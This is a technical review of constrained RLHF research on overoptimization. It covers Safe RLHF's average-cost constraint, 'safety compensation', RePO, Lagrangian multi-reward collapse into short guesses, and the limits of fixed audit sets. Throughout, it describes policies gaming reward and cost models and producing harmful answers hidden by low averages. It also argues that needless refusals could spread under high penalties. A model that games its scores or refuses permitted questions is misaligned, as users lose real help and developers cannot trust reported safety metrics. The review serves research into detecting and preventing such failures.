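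Li and colleagues note that the standard guarantee covers only the average of all the policies produced during training, whereas developers release the last one. Their correction extrapolates from the two most recent constraint violations, and they prove that it makes the last policy approach the solution too. On Alpaca-7B, standard updates ended with worse safety scores than the corrected ones. But they chose settings meant to make the standard updates unstable, with a policy learning rate about five times that of Dai and colleagues and a multiplier step size of 0.5 instead of 0.01 to 0.04. They also scored the results with the same reward and cost models used in training. The experiment shows that an adjusting multiplier can fail on a real language model, but not that it did in the 2023 runs.

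Dai and colleagues trained a policy with a threshold of zero and released it after the first round. Later tests of that policy give better evidence about those runs. Liu and colleagues measured an average cost of −11.64 for it. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured an average cost of −12.50 on a different set of prompts, and an average reward 0.71 points lower than Alpaca-7B's.

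An ideal constrained policy wouldn't give up reward to get so far below its limit. If the limit affected the policy, its average cost would be exactly zero, and if it didn't, the policy's reward would be at least as high as the starting model's. The result would be explained if the multiplier overshot and then declined slowly. A difference between the test and training prompts might also explain it, since the constraint applies only to the training prompts. Either way, the adjusting multiplier didn't stop the policy from pushing the cost score much lower than the constraint required.

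### Safety compensation

Low average cost scores can also hide harmful answers. Suppose a policy gives 100 answers, of which 90 have a cost of −5 and 10 have a cost of +8. The average is

$$\frac{90 \times (-5) + 10 \times 8}{100} = -3.7$$

This meets the threshold of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in the second and third rounds, even though one answer in ten is harmful. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation, because the low scores of the safe answers offset the high scores of the harmful ones.

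The threshold was supposed to guard against this. In slides for a 2024 conference, Dai and colleagues describe it as a way to "overshoot the constraint", since requiring an average of −3 leaves less room for answers above zero. But the amount of room depends on how low the safe answers score. If safe answers cost $-s$ and harmful ones cost $+h$, the policy meets the threshold as long as the harmful share is no more than

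$$\frac{s-3}{s+h}$$

With the scores above, up to 15 percent of answers can be harmful. If the safe answers score −12 instead, up to 45 percent can be harmful.

A policy can make room for harmful answers by lowering the cost scores of safe ones, because a positive multiplier rewards a lower cost score on every answer, even one that is already safe. Suppose the 90 safe answers start at −4 and the 10 harmful ones at +8. The average is −2.8, just above the threshold. The policy could meet the threshold by replacing two of the harmful answers with safe ones. It could also keep all ten harmful answers and lower each safe answer's score by about a quarter of a point, perhaps by adding a reassuring phrase. If the harmful answers have high rewards, the second option may sacrifice less reward.

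Fixed weighting also gives credit to answers that are already safe, but a harmful answer loses the same number of points no matter how the others score. With an adjusting multiplier, lower cost scores on safe answers bring down the average, which lowers the multiplier and therefore the penalty on harmful answers. Because of the constraint, exploiting the cost score on harmless questions can make the policy more willing to answer dangerous ones.

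To look for compensation, Peng and colleagues chose sets of training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was above, close to or already below zero. In the last set, nearly half the answers were still harmful according to the cost model, but Safe RLHF made no further progress because the constraint was already satisfied. In these tests, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch could still have a cost above zero at the end of training. They picked the prompts to make the problem visible, so this share isn't typical.

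But the problem also appears on ordinary test prompts. When Peng and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its average cost fell to −6.92, yet 23 percent of its answers still scored above zero, on the harmful side. Liu and colleagues' best policy had an average cost of −0.58, with a spread of 16.7 points. If that spread is a standard deviation and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, almost half of its answers were harmful by the same measure. Overshooting the limit may therefore have made the first-round Safe RLHF policy safer than one that met its constraint exactly.

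Several later methods respond to weaknesses in the average-cost constraint. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of cost scores with the reference model's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained policy meets its limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average is over the limit, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

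### Penalizing only the answers above the line

Peng and colleagues proposed a more direct solution in October 2024, called Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO). It replaces each cost score with its positive part, so the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r - \lambda \max(c, 0)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In each batch, training uses only the reward for answers with a cost of zero or less. For the rest, it balances reward against cost as Safe RLHF does. So lowering a safe answer's cost from −5 to −12 has no training benefit and can't offset a harmful answer.

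The penalty follows a different rule as well:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \min\big(\lambda_t + \alpha \cdot \text{average of } \max(c,0),\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

The average of the positive parts can't be negative, so the penalty never falls. It rises whenever any answer in the batch scores above zero, up to a cap that Peng and colleagues set at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for the Llama model. If the cost model wrongly scores some harmless answers above zero, the penalty will keep rising and could reach the cap. RePO would then train with a fixed weight on the positive part of the cost.

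The researchers trained both models with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. The reward, cost and first safety columns below come from the same reward and cost models. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judged safety on a separate and generally harder mix of prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
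|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

GPT-4o also rated RePO's answers safer, so the improvement isn't limited to the score that RePO trained against. But the change to the penalty may not have caused all of it. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that change alone, but for Alpaca-7B they used the released Safe RLHF policy instead of training a new one under matching conditions. For the Llama model, they trained both policies but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO. They also scaled down the reward's influence in RePO to discourage meaningless high-scoring text.

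Removing the credit for safe answers didn't stop the cost scores from falling far below zero, either. RePO's average cost score was even lower than Safe RLHF's, possibly because the policy avoided the penalty by switching to refusals, which have very low cost scores.

Peng and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so we don't know whether RePO makes a policy more evasive. Their test prompts were requests for things like hate speech, malicious instructions and physically dangerous advice. The only separate measure of helpfulness was the reward model used in training. GPT-4o also compared answers for overall quality, but it was instructed to prioritize harmlessness, so a needless refusal might not have counted much against an answer.

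The invented scores for the ibuprofen question suggest that RePO could either reduce or increase exploitation. Under its objective, the full answer scores $4 - 1.5\lambda$. The long but vague answer scores 3 and the refusal scores −1 at any penalty $\lambda$, because both have costs below zero. The refusal therefore never wins, whereas it wins at high multipliers under the ordinary constraint. But the vague answer wins whenever the penalty is above about 0.67, and in Peng and colleagues' runs the penalty started at 1 and could only rise. Under an average constraint, other answers could have offset the cost model's mistake about the full answer, but RePO penalizes that mistake every time.

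RePO may also shift exploitation from the cost score to the reward score, since only reward distinguishes one safe answer from another. In one published example, a user asks for a baseball player's home address. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B refuses in 14 words. The RePO version responds in about 160 words. It advises the user to follow the team on social media and to mask their own sensitive data, then ends with a disclaimer that a machine-learning model wrote the response. Both answers protect the player's privacy, but a reward model that favors length would probably score the second higher.

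## Do constraints prevent overoptimization in experiments, or cause it?

Testing how a constraint affects overoptimization requires a measure of quality that is separate from the training scores. Several experiments have used one, with conflicting results, though none trained on a harm score. Constraints stopped a small dialogue model from overoptimizing two scores in 2023, but in 2026 a method adapted from that work trained models to answer maths problems with nine-token guesses.

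### Stopping each score at its proxy point

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. They scored each line in two ways. METEOR measures how closely the line matches what the person really said next, counting shared words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

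The researchers scored the results by averaging six automatic measures, without human judges. Three of the measures compare the wording with the real line, and the other three capture the variety and length of the text. The researchers looked for a measure that would eventually fall as METEOR and intent rose, so the experiment shows what a constraint can do about overoptimization when it occurs, but not how often it occurs.

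The researchers first trained policies on one score at a time, with no KL penalty. As either score increased, quality rose and then fell. They call the score at which quality peaked the proxy point. To find a joint proxy point, they plotted quality from all these runs against both scores, fitted a smooth surface, and took its highest point. The joint point differed from the two points found separately.

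The difference arises because the two scores are correlated, so a policy trained on METEOR changes its intent score too. Each run follows one path across the surface, and the highest point on a path is usually not the summit. As an invented example, suppose that quality depends on scores $a$ and $b$ as

$$Q = 2a + 2b - a^2 - b^2 - ab$$

and that training on either score alone raises the other half as fast. Each separate run then peaks when its own score reaches 0.86. Stopping both scores at 0.86 gives a quality of 1.22, but stopping both at 0.67 gives 1.33. In this example, the separate runs put the limits too high because the other score lags behind, reaching only 0.43 by the peak. Its continued rise hides the harm from pushing the first score too far. In the experiment, too, the joint proxy point gave better results than the separate ones. A developer who tested a reward model and a cost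 model separately could make the same mistake.

Moskovitz and colleagues then compared four ways of using the proxy points:

| Variant | What the policy tries to do | Role of the proxy points |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Bring both scores to their targets | Targets, with fixed weights on the misses |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the reference model | Each score must be at least this high |
| All-PPO | Raise both scores | Each score must be at most this high |
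| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the reference model | Each score must equal this value |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reverse the usual problem. The policy tries to drift as little as possible while reaching its targets. With multipliers $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ for the two scores, the ideal ξ-PPO policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\xi_1 r_1(x,y) + \xi_2 r_2(x,y)\big)$$

A multiplier rises while its score is below target and falls once the score passes the target. If the multiplier becomes negative, training pushes the score back down. The multiplier in Safe RLHF can't do this because it never drops below zero.

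μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the best quality, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. μ-PPO let the intent score climb past its proxy point, which may explain the gap. Both beat ordinary PPO, which used fixed weights on the two scores and a KL penalty. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the researchers picked the fixed weights from ten trial runs, as many as they had used to find the proxy points.

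All-PPO did worse than those two, although it was the only variant that set a simple upper limit on each score. It encourages the policy to raise a score up to the limit and then discourages going past it. In one published run, the multipliers and scores swung widely. So the benefit doesn't seem to come from an upper limit alone. μ-PPO has no upper limit, but once both scores reach their proxy points, the policy gains nothing by raising them further.

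PPO-SAT also did worse than the two best variants despite having the same targets, so the targets alone weren't sufficient. It is less clear whether the adjusting weights or the goal of staying close to the reference model made the difference. Moskovitz and colleagues favour the weights as the explanation. A run of ξ-PPO with its final multipliers held fixed would have helped settle the question, but they don't report one.

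The thresholds had to be fairly precise. The main runs used 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. When the researchers lowered both by 10 percent, which is only 0.023 points for METEOR, quality improved faster at first but levelled off lower. When they raised both by 10 percent, the policy kept optimizing the scores past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered.

The most direct evidence about overoptimization came from longer training. The researchers tuned ordinary PPO and ξ-PPO for runs of 128,000 steps, then trained both for three times as long. The quality of the ξ-PPO policy was more stable. A fixed weighting tuned for one length of training may be wrong for a longer run, whereas a target sets the point at which optimization should stop.

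Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the thresholds within a single run. It tests a few pairs of thresholds, discards the worst and moves toward the better ones. It performed well with much less total training, but it still had to measure true quality repeatedly. The range of thresholds the policy could reach was also small, so the first guesses may already have included a good pair. The researchers acknowledge that every method they tried needs some access to the true objective, perhaps by pausing training to ask human evaluators. With a reward model and a cost model, those evaluators would have to judge both helpfulness and harm.

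### A threshold on a learned reward model

METEOR compares each answer with a real person's reply, which limits how much a policy can gain by writing something strange. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen et al., March 2025) tested whether a threshold still works with a learned reward model, which has no such reply to compare against.

They trained Alpaca-7B against proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and measured true quality with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. For one policy, they used a version of the 2023 method, in which they found a proxy point by experiment and constrained the reward score to stay below it.

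The constraint kept the proxy score close to the threshold, as intended, but the gold score kept changing as training continued. The researchers concluded that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins. They also found that letting the multiplier adjust during training made training less stable.

In the Gaussian example with reward, cost and harm, true harm also changed while the average cost score stayed at its limit. A proxy point found in one run is a good guide to another only if both policies reach that score with similar answers.

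In the same paper, the researchers also sorted answers by whether they contained any token that was very unlikely given the reward model's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model in 75.91 percent of comparisons for answers without such tokens, but in only 58.10 percent for answers with at least one, which is not much better than chance. The share of answers with such tokens grew during training, so a high proxy score could be a less reliable sign of a good answer later in training.

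This evidence is limited because the constrained policy was only a baseline for the researchers' own method, and they may have tuned that baseline less carefully. They also constrained one reward score, whereas the 2023 experiment balanced two.

### When the easier score takes over

A constraint can also fail when both scores are accurate. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when one score is much easier to earn than the other. Its model has a binary primary score, such as whether a maths answer is correct, and a binary auxiliary score, such as whether the answer is short.

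The policy chooses among three kinds of behaviour. One earns nothing. The other two are a shortcut that always earns the auxiliary score and an honest attempt at the problem:

| Behaviour | Chance of being correct | Chance of being short |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | $\eta$ | 1 |
| Honest attempt | $\eta + (1-\eta)\rho$ | $\eta$ |

Here $\eta$ is the chance that an answer earns both scores at once, and $\rho$ is the chance that an honest attempt is correct when it doesn't earn both. If training rewards the average of the two scores, the shortcut's expected reward exceeds the honest attempt's by

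$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

This is positive unless $\eta$ or $\rho$ equals 1. When an honest attempt succeeds, it and the shortcut each earn at least the value of a single score, but when the attempt fails, only the shortcut earns anything.

Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO, when $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1, the shortcut eventually takes over completely, no matter how rarely the policy uses it at the start. The proof follows the average update, so it leaves out sampling noise. The result holds for any way of combining the scores that treats them alike, gives credit for earning just one, and never gives less for earning both than for earning one.

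In their worked case, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.9. The shortcut is correct 10 percent of the time and always short. The honest attempt is correct 91 percent of the time and short 10 percent of the time. With the two scores averaged, the shortcut earns 0.55 and the honest attempt 0.505. Now suppose that correctness really matters nine times as much as brevity. The true rewards are

$$0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 0.91 + 0.1 \times 0.10 \approx 0.83$$

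The policy starts by making an honest attempt 45 percent of the time and taking the shortcut 5 percent of the time. At first, honest attempts become more common and the true reward rises. Then the policy slowly takes the shortcut more often, and the true reward falls toward 0.19. An advantage of just 0.045 in the training reward for the shortcut is enough to cause this.

The outcome is a failure only because correctness matters more to the user. If the user cared equally about both scores, the shortcut would be the better choice. In general, if the true weights are $w_P$ on the primary score and $w_A$ on the auxiliary score, the takeover reduces the true reward when $\rho\, w_P > w_A$.

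The theorem also assumes no KL penalty, and a strong enough penalty would prevent a shortcut with a small advantage from dominating. With the starting policy as the reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that the policy would take the shortcut only about 15 percent of the time, and the true reward would be 0.73. With $\beta = 0.01$, it would take the shortcut 91 percent of the time, and the true reward would be 0.25.

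### Short answers and negative numbers

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on hard maths problems, mainly with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The primary score measured whether the final answer was correct. In one experiment, the auxiliary score rewarded answers shorter than 200 tokens. In another, it imitated a flawed grader by rewarding negative final answers, although only about 5 percent of the problems have negative answers.

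They compared several ways of combining the scores, including a Lagrangian version adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues. The table shows results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Pass@4 is the share of problems where at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Brevity: short answers | Sign: pass@4 | Sign: negative answers |
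|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 479 | 2.4% | 0.140 | 0.7% |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 11.4% | 0.481 | 3.6% |
| Average of both scores | 0.138 | 9 | 100% | 0.026 | 99.9% |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 9 | 100% | 0.035 | 99.9% |
| Gating | 0.453 | 220 | 55.0% | 0.494 | 3.3% |

With the brevity reward, the Lagrangian policy ended up giving a bare number with almost no reasoning. Its pass@4 was the same as before training, while training on correctness alone more than tripled it. Its accuracy on single attempts rose from 6.8 to 12.7 percent, compared with 31.0 percent for training on correctness alone. The low score before training may be partly due to the 512-token limit on answers, which probably cut many of them off. The brevity reward therefore prevented most of the improvement the policy could have made. The sign reward left the policy far worse than before training.

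The appendix gives the constraint behind the Lagrangian results. It set a lower limit on the auxiliary score, requiring at least half of all answers to be short, or at least half to be negative. With $\nu$ for the multiplier and $\bar r_A$ for the share of answers in the latest batch that earned the auxiliary score, training used the reward $r_P + \nu\, r_A$ and the update

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \nu + 0.05\,(0.5 - \bar r_A)\}$$

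with a starting value of 0.5. No upper limit applied to either score, and the threshold of 0.5 did not come from a search for a proxy point.

For the sign reward, this constraint was bad from the start. Since about 5 percent of the right answers are negative, a policy that gives negative answers half the time must get at least 45 percent of the problems wrong. But the policy made nearly all its answers negative, far more than the constraint required.

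The gated policy also satisfied the brevity constraint, with 55 percent short answers, and was right on 28.2 percent of single attempts, compared with 12.7 percent for the Lagrangian policy. So the constraint was reasonable, but Lagrangian training failed to find a much better policy that the constraint allowed.

Once more than half the answers were short, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps, and the remaining training rewarded correctness alone. In the idealized problem, a multiplier of zero should give the same policy as training only on correctness. But the policy was still giving nine-token guesses when training ended at step 500. By then it probably wrote so few worked solutions that training had almost none to reinforce. These runs also had no KL penalty to pull it back toward the reference model's longer answers.

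GRPO probably contributes to the problem because it divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and two are short. The two short answers then get an advantage of 1.73 whether brevity is worth 0.5 points or 0.01. On problems the policy can't yet solve, lowering the multiplier therefore doesn't weaken the push toward short answers unless the multiplier reaches zero.

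The same effect makes fixed weights unreliable. When Li and colleagues gave the sign reward a weight of 0.1 and correctness 0.9, the larger model kept a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 it achieved with correctness alone. The smaller model's pass@4 fell to 0.040, and lower weights on the sign reward only delayed its collapse.

Gating avoids this by giving no credit for the auxiliary score unless the answer is correct:

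$$r_{\text{gate}} = r_P \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda r_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. At $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. Li and colleagues prove that under this reward the honest attempt takes over whenever it has some chance of success beyond joint success ($\rho$ above zero and $\eta$ below 1). To decide which score to use as the gate, they train briefly on each one alone and choose the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. They selected correctness every time, though they note that a small shift doesn't prove a score reflects what people want.

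The Lagrangian method didn't always collapse. With the brevity reward, Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters started at 50 and 55 percent accuracy on an easier set of problems and ended above 60 percent. Training on correctness alone brought both to 77 percent. Honest attempts succeeded much more often for these models, so the shortcut had less of an advantage. But some other ways of combining the scores did collapse in the same setting, so easier problems can't be the whole explanation. With the sign reward, both Llama models trained with the Lagrangian method fell to a pass@4 of 0.10 or less.

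Larger models can also fail when the scores are simply averaged. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on correctness and sign kept pace with the correctness-only model for most of the run, then collapsed to 4.4 percent accuracy. Li and colleagues didn't report a Lagrangian run at that size.

The experiments included a KL penalty with the averaged reward. At a coefficient of 0.01 the policies still collapsed, and at 1 they hardly learned anything. A useful penalty would most likely lie between these values, but the experiments didn't cover that range. They also didn't combine a KL penalty with the Lagrangian method, as Safe RLHF does.

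### Takeover without a constraint

The same kind of failure occurs without a constraint. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Yuan, Fan and colleagues trained models on maths with equally weighted rewards for correct answers, the required format and acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because the combined format and length rewards rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2.

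Yuan and colleagues describe two stages. First, adding up the scores hides which one an answer earned, so a correct answer in the wrong format can have the same total as a wrong answer in the right format. The policy then learns to earn the easy scores faster. As short, well-formatted wrong answers come to dominate, fewer groups contain a correct answer, and the policy has less to learn from. This would also explain why the Lagrangian policy stayed stuck after its multiplier reached zero.

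A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 55.9 percent accuracy on three maths benchmarks before training and 37.5 percent after training with equally weighted rewards. Three rules that adjust the weights during training all did better than equal weights, but only one beat the starting model. A rule that favours low-scoring rewards ended at 43.5 percent, and one that favours fast-improving rewards ended at 51.2 percent. The paper's own rule, which raises the weight of rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving, ended at 60.7 percent. Adjusting the weights can therefore help, but how much depends on what the adjustment responds to.

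The training algorithm matters too. With PPO instead of GRPO, equal weights gave an accuracy of 54.3 percent, almost the same as before training. That is relevant to Safe RLHF, which used PPO.

The researchers found a much smaller problem when they trained on a learned reward model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These scores tend to rise together, so one is less likely to improve at the expense of another. Equal weights raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 57.9 to 78.9, and their adaptive rule raised it to 79.5. However, they used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so these numbers can't show whether the policies were exploiting it. They left safety training for future work.

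### Why the results differ

The constraints in the successful and failed experiments had different effects on the incentive to keep raising a score:

| | Moskovitz and colleagues (ξ-PPO) | Li and colleagues (Lagrangian) |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy maximizes | Closeness to the reference model | Correctness plus weighted auxiliary score |
| Constraint | Both scores equal their proxy points | Auxiliary score earned at least half the time |
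| Source of the threshold | Separate measure of quality | Fixed at 0.5 |
| Lowest possible multiplier | Negative | Zero |
| If a score goes past its threshold | Training pushes it back | The push toward it stops |

The 2023 constraints set a stopping point for the policy and gave it an incentive to stay there. The 2026 constraint required more of something the policy could already get easily. The policy could satisfy it immediately with a guess of a few tokens, and it had no incentive to return to longer answers.

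The 2026 result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one, because Li and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method without its two most protective features, the proxy points and the goal of staying close to the reference model. The 2025 failure is harder to explain away, because that constraint did use an experimentally determined proxy point and still didn't keep true quality steady.

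Safe RLHF shares features with both. Like the Lagrangian runs that collapsed, it limits only one side of the cost score, its multiplier can't go negative, and its thresholds of 0 and −3 weren't proxy points. But it also uses PPO, a KL penalty and a supervised loss, all of which should make a collapse less likely. Its policy did better than policies trained with seven fixed weights, though that comparison didn't measure true quality over the course of training.

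### Could refusals take over like short answers?

Refusing is as easy for a language model as giving a short answer, and a cost model will nearly always score a refusal as harmless. Refusals could therefore plausibly spread in the same way, but this is an inference, because none of these experiments included a harm score. They tested brevity, the sign of a number, formatting and, in additional runs by Li and colleagues, the speed of computer programs. Yao and colleagues did find needless refusals when refusing reliably earned points, but they used fixed scoring rules and no constraint.

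The comparison is also imperfect, because most full answers to ordinary questions are harmless as well. Suppose that the reward model rates a full answer as helpful with probability $h$, and the cost model rates it as harmless with probability $s$. A refusal is always rated harmless and never helpful. If a harmless rating is worth $\lambda$ times as much as a helpful one, refusing earns more when

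$$\lambda > \frac{h}{1-s}$$

If $h = 0.8$, the refusal wins on a question about cooking, where $s$ might be 0.98, only when $\lambda$ exceeds 40. On the question about combining ibuprofen with paracetamol, where $s$ might be 0.5, it wins when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.6. A takeover by refusals should therefore begin with sensitive questions, and would spread to ordinary ones if the policy doesn't distinguish them well. Real cost scores favor refusals somewhat more than this example does, because refusals tend to get lower cost scores than even other harmless answers.

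The mixture of training prompts would matter too. If most prompts are ordinary questions, the average cost may already be below its limit, and the multiplier can stay low. Adding many prompts designed to provoke harmful responses raises the average cost and therefore the multiplier, which also applies to borderline questions. Safe RLHF added such prompts after its first round.

Gating wouldn't solve the problem as well as it did in maths. If an answer had to be helpful before it earned credit for safety, correctly refusing to explain how to make a poison would earn nothing. If an answer had to be safe first, helpfulness would count only for answers that the cost model rates as safe, so the full answer about ibuprofen would get no reward if the model wrongly flagged it. Li and colleagues designed gating for tasks with one clear main objective and left tasks with several main objectives for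 future work.

The nine-token guesses persisted after the multiplier reached zero, and the most worrying possibility is that refusals would too. In that case, a falling multiplier would not be enough to bring back full answers, because the policy would rarely write one for training to reinforce. Safe RLHF's KL penalty and supervised loss should help by keeping full answers reasonably likely. Researchers could test this by letting refusals spread under a high multiplier, setting the multiplier to zero, and measuring how quickly full answers return with and without the KL penalty and supervised loss.

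## How can exploitation be detected when both scores look good?

Papers on constrained fine-tuning often present their results as a scatter plot, with each answer's cost score on one axis and its reward score on the other. The points move toward lower cost and higher reward when training succeeds, but also when the policy exploits both scores. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the plot if the scores come from the models used in training, or from other models fitted to the same labels.

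### Plots drawn with related scorers

Dai and colleagues avoided the most obvious version of this problem by plotting scores from two "unified" models, which they trained on a balanced mix of comparisons from all three rounds and never used for fine-tuning. Alpaca-7B's answers fall about equally on both sides of the zero-cost line. The first two rounds of training shift the answers toward lower cost, and the third shifts them toward higher reward.

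The unified models ranked 73.95 percent of test pairs correctly for helpfulness and 70.44 percent for harm. More importantly, their labels came from the same annotation effort as those of the training models, so they probably share many of the same mistakes. Suppose a reward score is the sum of true helpfulness, an error that comes from the labels and an error peculiar to that network. Let these be independent, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A second network fitted to the same labels repeats the label error but has its own network error. In the earlier Gaussian model with $\beta = 1$, training against the first score gives

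$$\Delta(\text{first score}) = 2, \qquad \Delta(\text{second score}) = 1.5, \qquad \Delta(\text{true helpfulness}) = 1$$

Half of the gain in the first score is exploitation, but comparing the two scores reveals only half of that exploitation.

The plots also show a single answer per prompt, which the policy produced by always choosing the most likely next token. The constraint applies to randomly sampled answers, so the plots may miss harmful answers that the policy gives only occasionally.

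*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduces HC-RLHF and compares it with Safe RLHF, scoring both policies with the same reward and cost models used to train them. When both answers counted as safe, HC-RLHF's had the higher reward 70.2 percent of the time for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.2 percent for a Qwen model of the same size. GPT-4 also compared the Llama policies on 100 test prompts, rating HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 and Safe RLHF on 30, with the rest tied. The main text has no GPT-4 comparison for the Qwen model, where HC-RLHF's lead on reward was larger.

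HC-RLHF returns a policy only if it passes a safety test on $m$ held-out prompts:

$$\bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau$$

Here $\bar c$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the cost scores, and $t$ sets the confidence level. The test protects against an unrepresentative sample of prompts but not against a mistaken cost model, and a policy that refused every question would probably pass it.

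HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. The share of answers that the paper counts as safe, 97 to 99 percent, therefore depends partly on an arbitrary offset between the cost scores and the safety threshold.

Chittepu and colleagues call Safe RLHF's unified models "gold" and use them to test LARA, a method that does not change the language model's weights. LARA estimates a multiplier $\lambda$ from a small set of prompts. In its simplest form, the language model then writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. The researchers compared multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The unified models scored the answers as very harmful at 0 and much safer at 0.6, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, on a scale from 1 to 10,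 barely changed.

The researchers attribute this to the judge. Across all methods and multipliers, GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the unified models' scores. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities, and recommend the unified models for judging the trade-off. That may be right, but a low correlation doesn't show that the unified scores are accurate, since two columns of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. Alternatively, higher multipliers may have selected answers that scored well on related cost models without being much safer. Having people rate helpfulness and harm separately could settle the question.

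### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can be sufficient to detect exploitation, even with more answers and expert ratings. They consider a developer who removes a reward model's reliance on one feature and wants to know whether this improved the policy or just moved the bias elsewhere.

Their proof describes each answer with three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality. Before the repair, the reward is the sum of all three. Afterwards, it is confidence plus quality. In the fixed test set (the "audit" set), the three numbers are unrelated. But in the answers of the model being trained, length has a correlation of $\rho_{LC}$ with confidence and $\rho_{LQ}$ with quality. Removing length from the reward then changes the trained policy's averages by

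$$\Delta(\text{confidence}) = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta(\text{quality}) = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

The proof uses four reference models, shown here with $\beta = 1$:

| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but another feature shifted |
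| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, repair and audit answers, so any score computed from them, including ranking accuracy and win rate, must also be the same, even if the developer knows the true quality of every audit answer. The outcomes differ because the models being trained differ in which features occur together in their answers.

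The proof requires audit answers that don't come from the reference model. If the answers do come from it and the developer knows $\beta$, weighting each one by $\exp(r/\beta)$ gives an estimate of how the trained policy would behave. This works only when training changes the policy slightly. In the Gaussian model, the weighting multiplies the effective number of answers by $\exp(-2 D_{\text{KL}})$, so at a KL divergence of 3, a sample of 10,000 answers has an effective size of about 25.

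Fixed tests can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues describe a study in which Wen and others trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, then optimized a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard fixed test, had a rank correlation with output quality of 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for PPO. However, they measured quality with other reward models.

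The theorem covers repairs to a single reward, but the same reasoning should apply to a cost score. Whether harm gets past a constraint depends on how harm and reward vary together among the reference model's answers, which can't be determined from a cost model's accuracy on answers from another source.

Testing the optimized policies' own answers does separate the four outcomes. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in the policies' average quality and other unwanted features. Measuring those changes is the hard part, since the developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of features to track. The result covers only the features on the list, and only averages, so it could miss a policy that became safer on most prompts and more dangerous on a few.

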